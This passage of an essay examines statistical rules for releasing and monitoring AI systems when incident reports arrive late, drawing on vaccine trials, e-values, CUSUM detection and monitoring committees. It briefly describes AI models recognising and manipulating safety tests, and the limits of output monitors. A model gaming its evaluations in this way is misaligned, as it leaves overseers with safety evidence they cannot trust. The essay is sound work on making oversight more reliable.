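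A numerical example shows what delay does under each assumption. Suppose the accepted limit is 1 incident in 10,000 sessions, and staff review a trial release of 30,000 sessions, all of which took place on day 0. Reports of incidents arrive after an exponentially distributed lag with a mean of 30 days. By day 7, the share of incidents that staff know about is

1 − exp(−7/30) = 21%.

Staff who presume a system is safe will halt it only if they see too many incidents. A system at the permitted risk limit causes three incidents on average and reaches seven or more in 3% of cases, so halting at seven keeps false stops rare. Once all reports are in, this rule halts 79% of systems with three times the permitted risk. On day 7, when reports are still missing, it halts 0.3% of them. Lowering the threshold to three incidents to allow for the missing reports raises that figure to only 29%.

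The type I error rate, here the rate of false stops, does not rise in either version. The delay reduces power, as it does in a trial of a drug that works late, so more of the harmful systems pass. The company has not broken any promise about these false gos, because a test of this kind never limited them.

### When release means rejecting the null hypothesis

Now suppose that staff presume the risk is above the limit and release the system only if they can reject that presumption from the data. The simplest rule is to require a record with no incidents. A system at the limit has no incidents in n sessions with probability (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at 29,956 sessions. Requiring about 30,000 sessions without an incident therefore holds the false-go rate to 5% if staff know of every incident. Kaur also gives the figure of 29,956 and calls a mistaken release "false certification".

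On day 7 they know of only 21%. The number of known incidents then has a mean of 3 × 0.21 = 0.62, and the probability that it is zero is exp(−0.62), or 54%. More generally,

false-go rate = exp{−n · p · F(t)},

where p is the limit and F(t) is the share of incidents known by day t.

| Day of review | Share of incidents known | False-go rate with 30,000 sessions | Sessions needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
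| 7 | 21% | 54% | 144,000 |
| 14 | 37% | 33% | 80,000 |
| 30 | 63% | 15% | 47,000 |
| 60 | 86% | 7.5% | 35,000 |
| 90 | 95% | 5.8% | 32,000 |

Under this null hypothesis, delayed harm raises the type I error rate. The company could bring the rate back to 5% on day 7 by running 144,000 sessions, but a system at the limit would cause about 14 incidents in those sessions, and staff would know of only three. The example also understates the problem because it places every session on day 0. If people used the system evenly through the week, staff would know of 11% of the incidents, and the false-go rate would be 72%.

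Late reports also make the test look better. A system with a tenth of the permitted risk fails the no-incident rule 26% of the time once all reports are in, but only 6% of the time on day 7. A team that reviews early will therefore see fewer good systems fail and may conclude that its process has improved.

Drug trials avoid the higher error rate because a patient who is waiting for a blood test does not count as cured. In the example, a session without a report counts as a session without harm, which produces the 54%. Staff would need to know how long reports take to correct this, and 30 days may be optimistic, since Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip.

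Delays in learning of incidents affect risk estimates as well as hypothesis tests. Some critics reject testing altogether, and *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* argues that risk assessors mainly estimate how large a risk is, and that sorting things into safe and unsafe is an outdated picture of their work. After n sessions without an incident, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about 3/n, so 30,000 sessions with no known incident seem to exclude rates above 1 in 10,000. If staff would know of only 21% of incidents by then, the data exclude only rates above about 1 in 2,100.

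The 5% level is a convention, and Kaur proposes basing the standard on how bad each of the two mistakes would be. Suppose a false go is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and harm rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 seem equally likely beforehand. Release is then justified only if a clean record is at least 100 times as probable under the lower rate. This takes about 92,000 clean trials if results are immediate, or about 443,000 sessions on day 7 with the late reports in the example.

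### A vaccine trial that tested both hypotheses

Investigators can use both null hypotheses in one study. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The vaccine caused some cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Estimates of the risk in *Rotavirus Vaccines* range from 1 in 4,670 to 1 in 9,474 vaccinated infants. There were signs of the problem in the trials before licensing, but those trials were too small to establish it.

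When Merck developed a second vaccine, it therefore ran a trial with about 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) explains the design.

- During the trial, the null hypothesis was that the vaccine did not raise the risk. A monitoring board looked at the data after every confirmed case and could recommend stopping if the vaccine group had significantly more cases.
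- At the end, the vaccine passed only if the data ruled out a relative risk above 10. With eight cases in total, no more than four could be in the vaccine group.

The designers chose not to correct for the repeated looks during the trial. Because rejecting the first hypothesis meant stopping, the only errors the extra looks could add were false stops, which the designers accepted to protect the infants. In simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of being stopped early, while one with RotaShield's pattern of risk had at least an 85% chance.

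The opposite mistake was possible at the final test, where the vaccine would have passed too easily if it had caused cases that nobody had yet recorded. Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, completed follow-up for more than 99.9% of infants, and counted only infants with complete follow-up towards the planned sample size. The investigators knew from an earlier vaccine, RotaShield, that most cases came within a week, so they could choose 42 days as a wide margin. Developers of a new kind of AI system seldom have a precedent for how soon harm will appear.

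### Retries and gates

Delay and repetition can both raise the false-go rate, but repetition does so only when each extra decision is another chance to pass. If a company may retry a test until it passes, and each of five independent attempts has a 5% false-go rate, a dangerous system gets through with probability

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

Perini and colleagues warn of a related practice at Meta, where staff often keep collecting data when they should abandon a failing experiment. This gives the product more chances to cross the upper limit. Waiting for more data after a success wastes time but does not raise the false-positive rate.

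When staff repair a system after a failed test, the next attempt tests a different system, and if the repair worked, passing is the right result. The 22.6% applies to repairs that leave the risk unchanged, which staff cannot identify in advance. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses this problem for AI systems that analyse experiments and keep changing. Its method freezes each proposed version and tests it on new data simulated under the null hypothesis. However many versions are proposed, the probability of ever deploying one with too high an error rate stays below a chosen limit. Such data can be simulated for a bioequivalence study, but not for the effects of using a chatbot for a year.

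When a system must pass every gate, adding gates makes a wrong approval less likely and a wrong stop more likely. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at Spotify, where a change must improve at least one success metric and pass every "guardrail", a test that it does not make something else unacceptably worse. They prove that the guardrail tests need no correction for type I error, because no single one can approve the change. The guardrails do reduce power, however. If each of ten independent guardrails passes a good product 80% of the time, the product passes all ten less than 11% of the time. Similarly, with five independent safety gates and a 5% false-stop rate at each, 22.6% of safe systems fail at least one.

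The next table applies the no-incident rule from the earlier example to a system whose risk is at the limit.

| Procedure | False-go rate, all reports known | False-go rate on day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 5% | 54% |
| Up to five attempts with new sessions, released at the first pass | 22.6% | 98% |
| Five gates for five different risks, one of them at its limit | At most 5% | At most 54% |

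Five gates that test the same risk would be much stricter than one if each used independent data. Reviewing the same sessions five times doesn't have this effect. If staff review the 30,000 sessions on each of days 3 to 7 and require a clean record every time, the false-go rate is 54%, as with a single review on day 7, because a record that is clean on day 7 was also clean on the days before. A company that counts its early reviews as separate layers of protection may overestimate its safety, since each review can miss the same late reports.

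The rotavirus trial allowed something like retries at the end. If the vaccine did not pass with 60,000 infants, the investigators could enrol 10,000 more at a time, up to a total of 100,000, and they did so once. Each attempt included all the earlier data, so the error inflation was smaller than for independent retries. The statisticians adjusted the final confidence interval for this inflation.

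### People exposed before a signal

Even a test with perfect error rates cannot protect people who start using a system before its harm becomes visible. Suppose a million people start using an AI system every week, it harms 1 in 100,000 of them soon afterwards, and reports take four weeks to arrive. The system would harm ten people a week, or about 40 before the first reports arrive.

The first report is seldom enough to decide whether to stop. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the United States suspended RotaShield after 15 reports, less than a year after its introduction. At ten reports a week, the fifteenth would arrive about a week and a half after the first, and about 55 people would have been harmed by then.

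If the harm takes four weeks to develop, the first cases appear when four million people have started and about 40 of them are on course to be harmed. Withdrawing the system could still help those 40 if the harm requires continued use. If the harm is immediate and only the reports are late, withdrawal can only protect later users.

Vaccine regulators have methods for detecting harm in near real time, but *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* explains that these suit brief exposures followed by acute illness within a known period. They work less well for outcomes such as cancer, which can take years to appear, and the review found no published use of them for medicines other than vaccines. A chatbot used every day is more like a long-term medicine than a vaccine.

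Waiting for complete evidence before release doesn't fully solve the problem, because some evidence comes only from use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes how developers can resolve their uncertainty only by deploying cars at scale, but that uncertainty is too large to justify deploying them. The paper proposes combining testing before deployment with sound engineering, feedback from the road and a strong safety culture. This makes the decision to deploy more responsible, but the first passengers still bear an unmeasured risk.

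### Differences that trial theory does not cover

Misuse of an AI system, unlike a drug's side effects, depends on people trying to cause it. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot guarantee its safeguards against "continually adaptive attackers". The number of incidents in the first month depends partly on what attackers have learned by then. As they learn more, the rate can rise even if the model, the users and the reporting lag stay the same. Correcting the early count for late reports would not predict that rise.

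Anthropic also expects that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Kaur considers a model that recognises a test and then follows a single strategy throughout. Each further prompt mostly measures that strategy again, so the total evidence stays below a fixed limit however many prompts are added.

Counting incidents is impractical for very rare harms. Kaur calculates that keeping the chance of false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572 trials without a harmful result, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. When a catastrophe must not happen even once, a company cannot wait for incidents and compare their number with a limit, so the case for release has to rest on other evidence, such as a demonstration that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause it.

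AI companies also have an advantage over trial investigators because they can try to provoke a failure instead of waiting for one. In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

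Companies can also search stored transcripts again when they learn what to look for, and they can withdraw a model quickly, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. These advantages apply mainly to harm that appears in a model's outputs. If harm develops over months in the people who read those outputs, a company has to follow those people for as long as a clinical trial would.

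## Checkpoint designs that allow for delay

The trial release of 30,000 sessions had a 54% false-go rate on day 7 because staff counted every session without a report as harmless. They can avoid this by giving recent sessions less weight until reports have had time to arrive.

### Counting mature exposure

Mature exposure is exposure weighted by the share of its eventual outcomes that staff would know by now. If nᵢ sessions took place on day sᵢ, the mature exposure on day t is

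M(t) = Σ nᵢ F(t − sᵢ),

where F(a) is the share of incidents that staff know about a days after the session. In the example F(7) is 21%, so the 30,000 sessions amount to about 6,200 mature ones on day 7. The no-incident rule keeps its 5% false-go rate if staff wait for 30,000 mature sessions, on whatever days those sessions took place.

Vaccine researchers use the same correction. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, tested whether monthly checks of insurance claims would have caught side effects among more than 43 million vaccinated people. They compared the number of cases with the number expected from pre-pandemic rates, which they reduced to allow for claims that had not yet arrived. The method signaled myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and severe allergic reactions before the Korean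 authorities acted. It gave no signal for a bowel condition used as a control because vaccines are not thought to cause it.

Jeong and colleagues had two estimates of how fast claims arrive and used the faster one, which raises the expected number of cases and makes false signals rarer. This is cautious when the null hypothesis is that a vaccine is safe. A company that has to reject a presumption of danger should assume the slower speed, because overestimating F leads to false go decisions.

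Mature exposure corrects for late reports. It also works for delayed onset if F includes the time before the harm begins, but then someone has to know that time. The reports received so far are a poor guide to F because the slow ones have yet to arrive. On day 7 of the example, the reports received took 3.4 days on average, and an analyst who estimated F from that average would put F(7) at 88% instead of 21%.

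Past data can also change. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example in which four people fall ill after a vaccination, all within the 28-day risk period. If the vaccine is harmless, each case has a one-in-three chance of falling in that period, so the probability of all four doing so is 1.2%, and the test gives a signal. If a later review moves one case outside the period, the evidence is much weaker, because at least three of the four cases would fall in the period 11% of the time even with a harmless vaccine. Silva and Maro propose deciding beforehand how many miscounted cases the test must tolerate and setting the thresholds accordingly.

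AI companies need a similar margin, since Anthropic did not discover a January break-in until August. Under the no-incident rule, staff could allow for one undiscovered incident by requiring about 47,000 mature sessions instead of 30,000. A system at the risk limit has only a 5% chance of causing one incident or none in that many sessions.

### Pacing a rollout by the reporting lag

A company that keeps expanding access while it waits for reports keeps adding exposure that is too recent to judge. If use grows exponentially at a rate g and reports arrive after an exponentially distributed lag with mean L, the share of incidents so far that have been reported to staff approaches 1/(1 + gL). The table assumes a mean lag of 30 days.

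| Time for use to double | Share of incidents known |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 25% |
| 2 weeks | 40% |
| 30 days | 59% |
| 60 days | 74% |
| 90 days | 81% |

The share of incidents that staff know about does not improve as long as use keeps growing. If use doubles every week, staff will know of only a quarter of the incidents in both the tenth week and the twentieth.

In a lag-paced rollout, access grows only as earlier exposure matures. One way to do this is to cap immature exposure, which is total exposure minus mature exposure. If the company thinks the harm rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 sessions and will accept at most 20 unseen incidents on average, it must keep immature exposure at or below 20,000 sessions. It therefore needs an upper bound on the harm rate as well as an estimate of the lag.

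Pacing becomes impractical when the lag is long compared with the life of a model. Waiting 90 days at each of five stages takes 15 months, whereas Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after about two months. Pacing also reveals little if early users differ from later ones, as vetted security organisations differ from the general public.

### Pausing before deciding

Hampson and Jennison's trial design separates the decision to stop recruiting from the decision about the treatment. An AI company could likewise pause an expansion on weak evidence, then decide whether to resume it once the reports are in.

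In the example of 30,000 sessions, suppose staff pause a system at the first known incident. By day 7, this rule pauses 85% of systems with three times the permitted risk, while a rule that waits for three incidents pauses only 29%. The first-incident rule also pauses 6% of systems with a tenth of the permitted risk. That rate of false stops would be high if the stops were permanent, but a pause of a few weeks does much less harm. Jeong and colleagues likewise treat a signal as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that a vaccine causes harm.

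The company has to decide beforehand what evidence would end a pause, or commercial pressure may end it before the reports arrive. A pause does not help against harm that has not begun, because there is no early report to trigger the pause.

### A budget for retries

A company can also limit the total false-go rate over all attempts to release a system, much as error spending does over the looks in a trial. It might allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous rate for each later one. The total then stays below 5% however many attempts the company makes, even if none of its repairs work.

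The budget requires a modest amount of extra data. The first attempt needs about 36,900 mature sessions without an incident, and each later attempt needs 6,900 more than the one before. But the budget only works if staff also correct for late reports.

The company also has to say in advance when a repaired system counts as a new one, or it could reset the budget by changing the version number. Silva and Maro mention vaccine monitoring in which analysts restarted error spending as though they had not yet spent any, and consider this unsatisfactory.

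### Early indicators in place of late harms

In trials, early measurements can help investigators decide when to stop recruiting. Companies that monitor AI systems may want to go further and use an early indicator instead of the late outcome. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of using hospital readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90 days. They warn that such substitutes can become less reliable over time.

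Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true outcomes to correct a large number of predicted ones. In its simplest form, their estimate of the risk is

average predicted harm in unchecked cases + average of (true harm − predicted harm) in checked cases.

This method is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, as long as the checked cases are representative. It therefore suits outcomes that are expensive to check, such as those that require experts to read each conversation. It does not help when harm takes six months to appear, because the true outcomes of recent cases are not yet known. A developer could estimate the correction from people who used an older model, but would have to assume that the indicator predicts harm equally well for the new one.

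Indicators work better for harm that is visible in a model's output. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) had a second model score answers as they were generated, and the monitor raised an alarm when the score fell below a threshold. The monitor caught nearly all harmful answers in one dataset using a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another using a general-purpose model.

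### Tests that allow a look at any time

Staff at an AI company can look at incoming data every hour and may want to act immediately. An anytime-valid test controls the type I error rate no matter when they look or stop.

*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains such tests as a betting game. A statistician who doubts the null hypothesis starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis before each observation. The odds ensure that no bet has an expected profit if the null hypothesis is true. The statistician's expected capital is then at most 1, even at a moment the statistician chooses by looking at the data. Statisticians call a betting score with this property an e-process.

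Suppose that the statistician stops as soon as the capital reaches 1/α, and let P be the probability that this ever happens when the null hypothesis is true. Because the capital is never negative, its expected value at the stop is at least P × 1/α. That value cannot exceed 1, so

P(the capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

This is Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as an extension of Markov's inequality to all times at once. A test with a 5% error rate can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as the capital reaches 20.

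For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that a model answers at least 90% of questions correctly, and an auditor suspects that the true figure is 70%. The auditor multiplies the capital by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9 after each correct answer and by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after each wrong one. If the model is right exactly 90% of the time, the expected multiplier is

0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1,

and if it is right more often, the expected multiplier is below 1. After 20 questions with six wrong answers, the capital is 3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴ = 21.6, so the auditor can reject the null hypothesis. With five wrong answers it is only 5.6. The auditor can then keep asking questions without any correction for having looked.

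A threshold that allows this freedom is usually stricter than it needs to be. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a lower threshold for analysts who commit to a last look. They can still stop earlier, but the error rate may no longer hold if they continue past the last look.

Zhou and colleagues built their adaptive audits on scores of this kind. The auditor can choose each question based on earlier answers, because no bet has an expected profit if the model meets the standard on every sufficiently large group of inputs. In simulations based on science questions, an auditor who already knew the model's weak area could expose it with 15 to 25 observations.

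Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that uses a language model to extract social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. Its output matched that of human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on those with low agreement. They report that their tests can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

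A company can act on a fault as soon as it has enough evidence, but it needs a minimum wait before it can conclude that the search for a weakness has failed and pass the model. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the search will find a weakness within an agreed number of observations. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before that number is reached, no anytime-valid test of this hypothesis can have more power than its type I error rate. Until then, a test with a 5% error rate has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that deserves to pass.

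*CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to ordinary benchmark scores. It selects the most informative questions from a fixed pool, estimates the model's results on the rest, and stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough. In experiments, it needed to evaluate 54–62% fewer questions than existing methods. But it assumes that the model does not change and that each result is available as soon as someone evaluates the answer.

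The size of the pool also limits precision. If half of a 5% error allowance goes to the difference between the pool and the wider population, a pool of 10,000 questions adds about 1.5 percentage points to each side of the interval. That margin is acceptable for a score of 80%, but not for deciding whether a harm occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

### What these tests cannot do about late harm

An e-process can also test the presumption that a system is dangerous. In the release example, staff could bet that the incident rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. Each clean session multiplies the capital by about 1.00009, and each incident divides it by 10. The capital reaches 20 after about 33,300 clean sessions, plus about 25,600 more for each incident.

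If staff place all these bets on day 7, they will score many harmful sessions as clean. The bets are then no longer fair, so Ville's inequality does not apply. For a system at the risk limit, the expected capital after 33,300 sessions is about 11 instead of 1, and the system has a 50% chance of passing.

Delay by itself does not invalidate such a test. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves, for one kind of monitoring, that the guarantee still holds with late results if the delay is unrelated to the outcomes. Random audits that always take two weeks meet this condition, but incident reports do not, because only harmful sessions produce them, and only after some time. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) corrects for audits whose return time may depend on the result by widening the confidence interval to allow for what the pending audits might show.

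Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, study online experiments in which the treatment can change both whether an event happens and when. Their confidence intervals are valid at every moment, but they describe only the events that would have occurred by that moment if everyone had received one version or the other. Lindon and Kallus point out that which version is better may depend on how long one waits.

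If a harm has a delayed onset, such an interval could correctly show no difference after one month and a large difference after six. A company would therefore be wrong to treat the one-month result as evidence about the sixth month.

The guarantee also weakens when staff must estimate the odds, for instance because they do not know the exact reporting lag. *Asymptotic e-processes* (Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer, 2026) shows that small errors in the bets compound, so the guarantee may hold only up to a limited number of observations. If each bet has an expected profit of 0.1%, the expected capital after 1,000 bets is 2.7 times the starting capital.

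### Detecting a change

If harm may begin at an unknown time, staff need a method for detecting a change in the data. An ordinary betting score detects a change slowly because it loses most of its capital during a long safe period. In the example with 90% accuracy, the capital falls to about 0.00001 after 100 questions with ten wrong answers. If accuracy then drops to 70%, the auditor needs about 95 more questions for the capital to reach 20.

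Averaging risk since launch has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues' monitor compares the average risk since the start of deployment with a limit. If the risk is 1% for 100 days and then jumps to 5%, the average does not exceed a limit of 2% until 34 days after the jump, even with perfect data.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method prevents good results in the past from hiding a later fault. It follows the logarithm of the betting score but never lets it fall below zero:

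Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln Lₜ),

where Lₜ is the multiplier for the latest observation. An alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h.

A method that runs indefinitely will sooner or later give a false alarm. Designers therefore control the average run length, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Setting h to ln γ makes the average run length at least γ. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, show that, when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly

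ln γ / D,

where D measures how clearly each observation distinguishes the new situation from the old. For a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70%, D is 0.154.

| Average questions before a false alarm | Approximate questions needed to detect the drop |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 90 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer thus requires only about 15 more questions. How long that takes depends on how fast data arrives. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that a delay of 60 observations is two months with daily data and one second with 60 observations a second.

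Late reports delay detection further. Suppose a system has 10,000 sessions a day, its incident rate rises from 1 to 3 per 10,000 sessions, and staff accept one false alarm in about 1,000 days. With immediate reports, CUSUM takes about 12 days to detect the increase, during which 37 incidents occur. With a mean reporting lag of 30 days, detection takes seven weeks by a rough calculation, and more than 140 incidents occur in that time.

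Staff also need to choose whether to track incidents by calendar date or by each user's length of use. If harm begins after three months of use, it starts on a different date for each user, and a steady stream of new users can hide it in the overall rate. A chart of incidents by length of use would show it more clearly. A company that runs many charts must allow for their combined false alarms. If 100 independent charts each give one false alarm per 1,000 days, the company will get one about every ten days.

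Some changes in the inputs are harmless, so the monitor in *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild ones and is designed to identify the cause when it raises an alarm. Even a good monitor cannot show that a system is safe enough to release, because its baseline is a period that people already consider acceptable.

### Independent monitoring committees

All these rules can fail if the people who apply them also want the product to launch. In a trial, an independent committee sees the interim results and the sponsor usually does not. A similar committee for AI checkpoints could guard against cutting short the wait for delayed reports.

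The committee needs a written charter and the power to pause an expansion. Before the results arrive, the charter should fix the assumed reporting lag, the required mature exposure and the number of retries allowed. The committee also needs some discretion, because the first sign of trouble may be something the rules don't cover.

An AI company runs its own service and sees its logs, so a committee could not keep incidents secret from the company as a trial committee can. The committee could still hide some tests from the developers and commission its own follow-up of long-term users. It would also need quick access to data, because a review as slow as METR's of Anthropic's July models would add to the delays the committee is supposed to manage.

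### Surveillance after release

No statistical correction can make up for reports that nobody collects, and medical AI is a discouraging precedent. Dolin and colleagues cite a review of the public approval documents for 692 AI-based health tools registered with the FDA, which found plans for a prospective surveillance study after release for only 62 of them (9%). Some of the other manufacturers may monitor their devices without saying so in those documents.

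Newer documents look no better. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 519 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 and found evidence of traceability, which includes continuous evaluation and logging, in 8.3%. The study had already excluded 586 summaries for containing no relevant evidence, so about 4% of all the summaries screened had evidence of traceability.

Incident reports do little to fill the gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that reports in the FDA's database were often incomplete or inaccurate and left out the main risks of AI devices, such as training data that do not represent the patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.8% of devices were recalled but only 5.2% had a reported adverse event, so some recalled devices had no reported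 adverse event.

Most of these devices do one narrow task, such as reading a scan, and a doctor can often check the result later. Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their proposals because monitoring them raises further problems. A surveillance plan for a general chatbot would have to name the harms to look for, estimate how long each takes to appear and be reported, and follow a group of users for at least that long.

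### The cost of waiting and of a false go

Waiting also delays the benefits of a safe system. Suppose that, before the trial release of 30,000 sessions, staff believe there is a 10% chance that the system has three times the permitted risk and a 90% chance that it has a tenth of the permitted risk. If they receive no incident reports, the chance that the system has the higher risk falls to 1.8% by day 7, 0.4% by day 14 and 0.05% by day 30.

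Whether to keep waiting depends on how bad a false go is compared with a day's delay. Waiting from day 7 to day 14 is worthwhile if a false go is at least as bad as about 500 days of delay. The threshold for waiting from day 14 to day 30 is about 4,100 days. A short wait is therefore easy to justify when most reports arrive within weeks, but further waiting becomes harder to justify as the remaining risk falls.

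When onset is delayed, the benefit of waiting does not decline in this way. If a harm first appears after six months of use, almost all the benefit of waiting comes after the sixth month. A company that suspects such a harm has to choose between a long wait and a reversible release with surveillance that would detect the harm.

A developer loses that choice by publishing a model's weights. Anyone can download the model and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall the copies, watch how people use them or stop users from removing the safeguards. In the earlier example of a system that harms ten people a week, withdrawing it after the fifteenth report kept the number of people harmed to about 55. If downloaded copies stayed in use at the same level for two years, the number would be about 1,000.

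The developer therefore has to gather its evidence before publication. It could first offer the model as a hosted service and wait for that exposure to mature. It should also set a much lower false-go rate. Under the no-incident rule, a fiftyfold reduction, from 5% to 0.1%, raises the requirement only from 30,000 to about 69,000 mature sessions.

Hosted use still does not show what happens when people retrain the model or remove its safeguards. Testers can try such changes themselves, but they cannot anticipate everything that outsiders will do over several years. When the risk is severe misuse, publishing the model is justified only by evidence that even a modified version could not do much damage.

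A developer that keeps the weights private can still publish them later, but publishing them cannot be undone. The delay does keep researchers and small companies from studying and adapting the model, and it prevents less harm if an equally capable model is already available for download.
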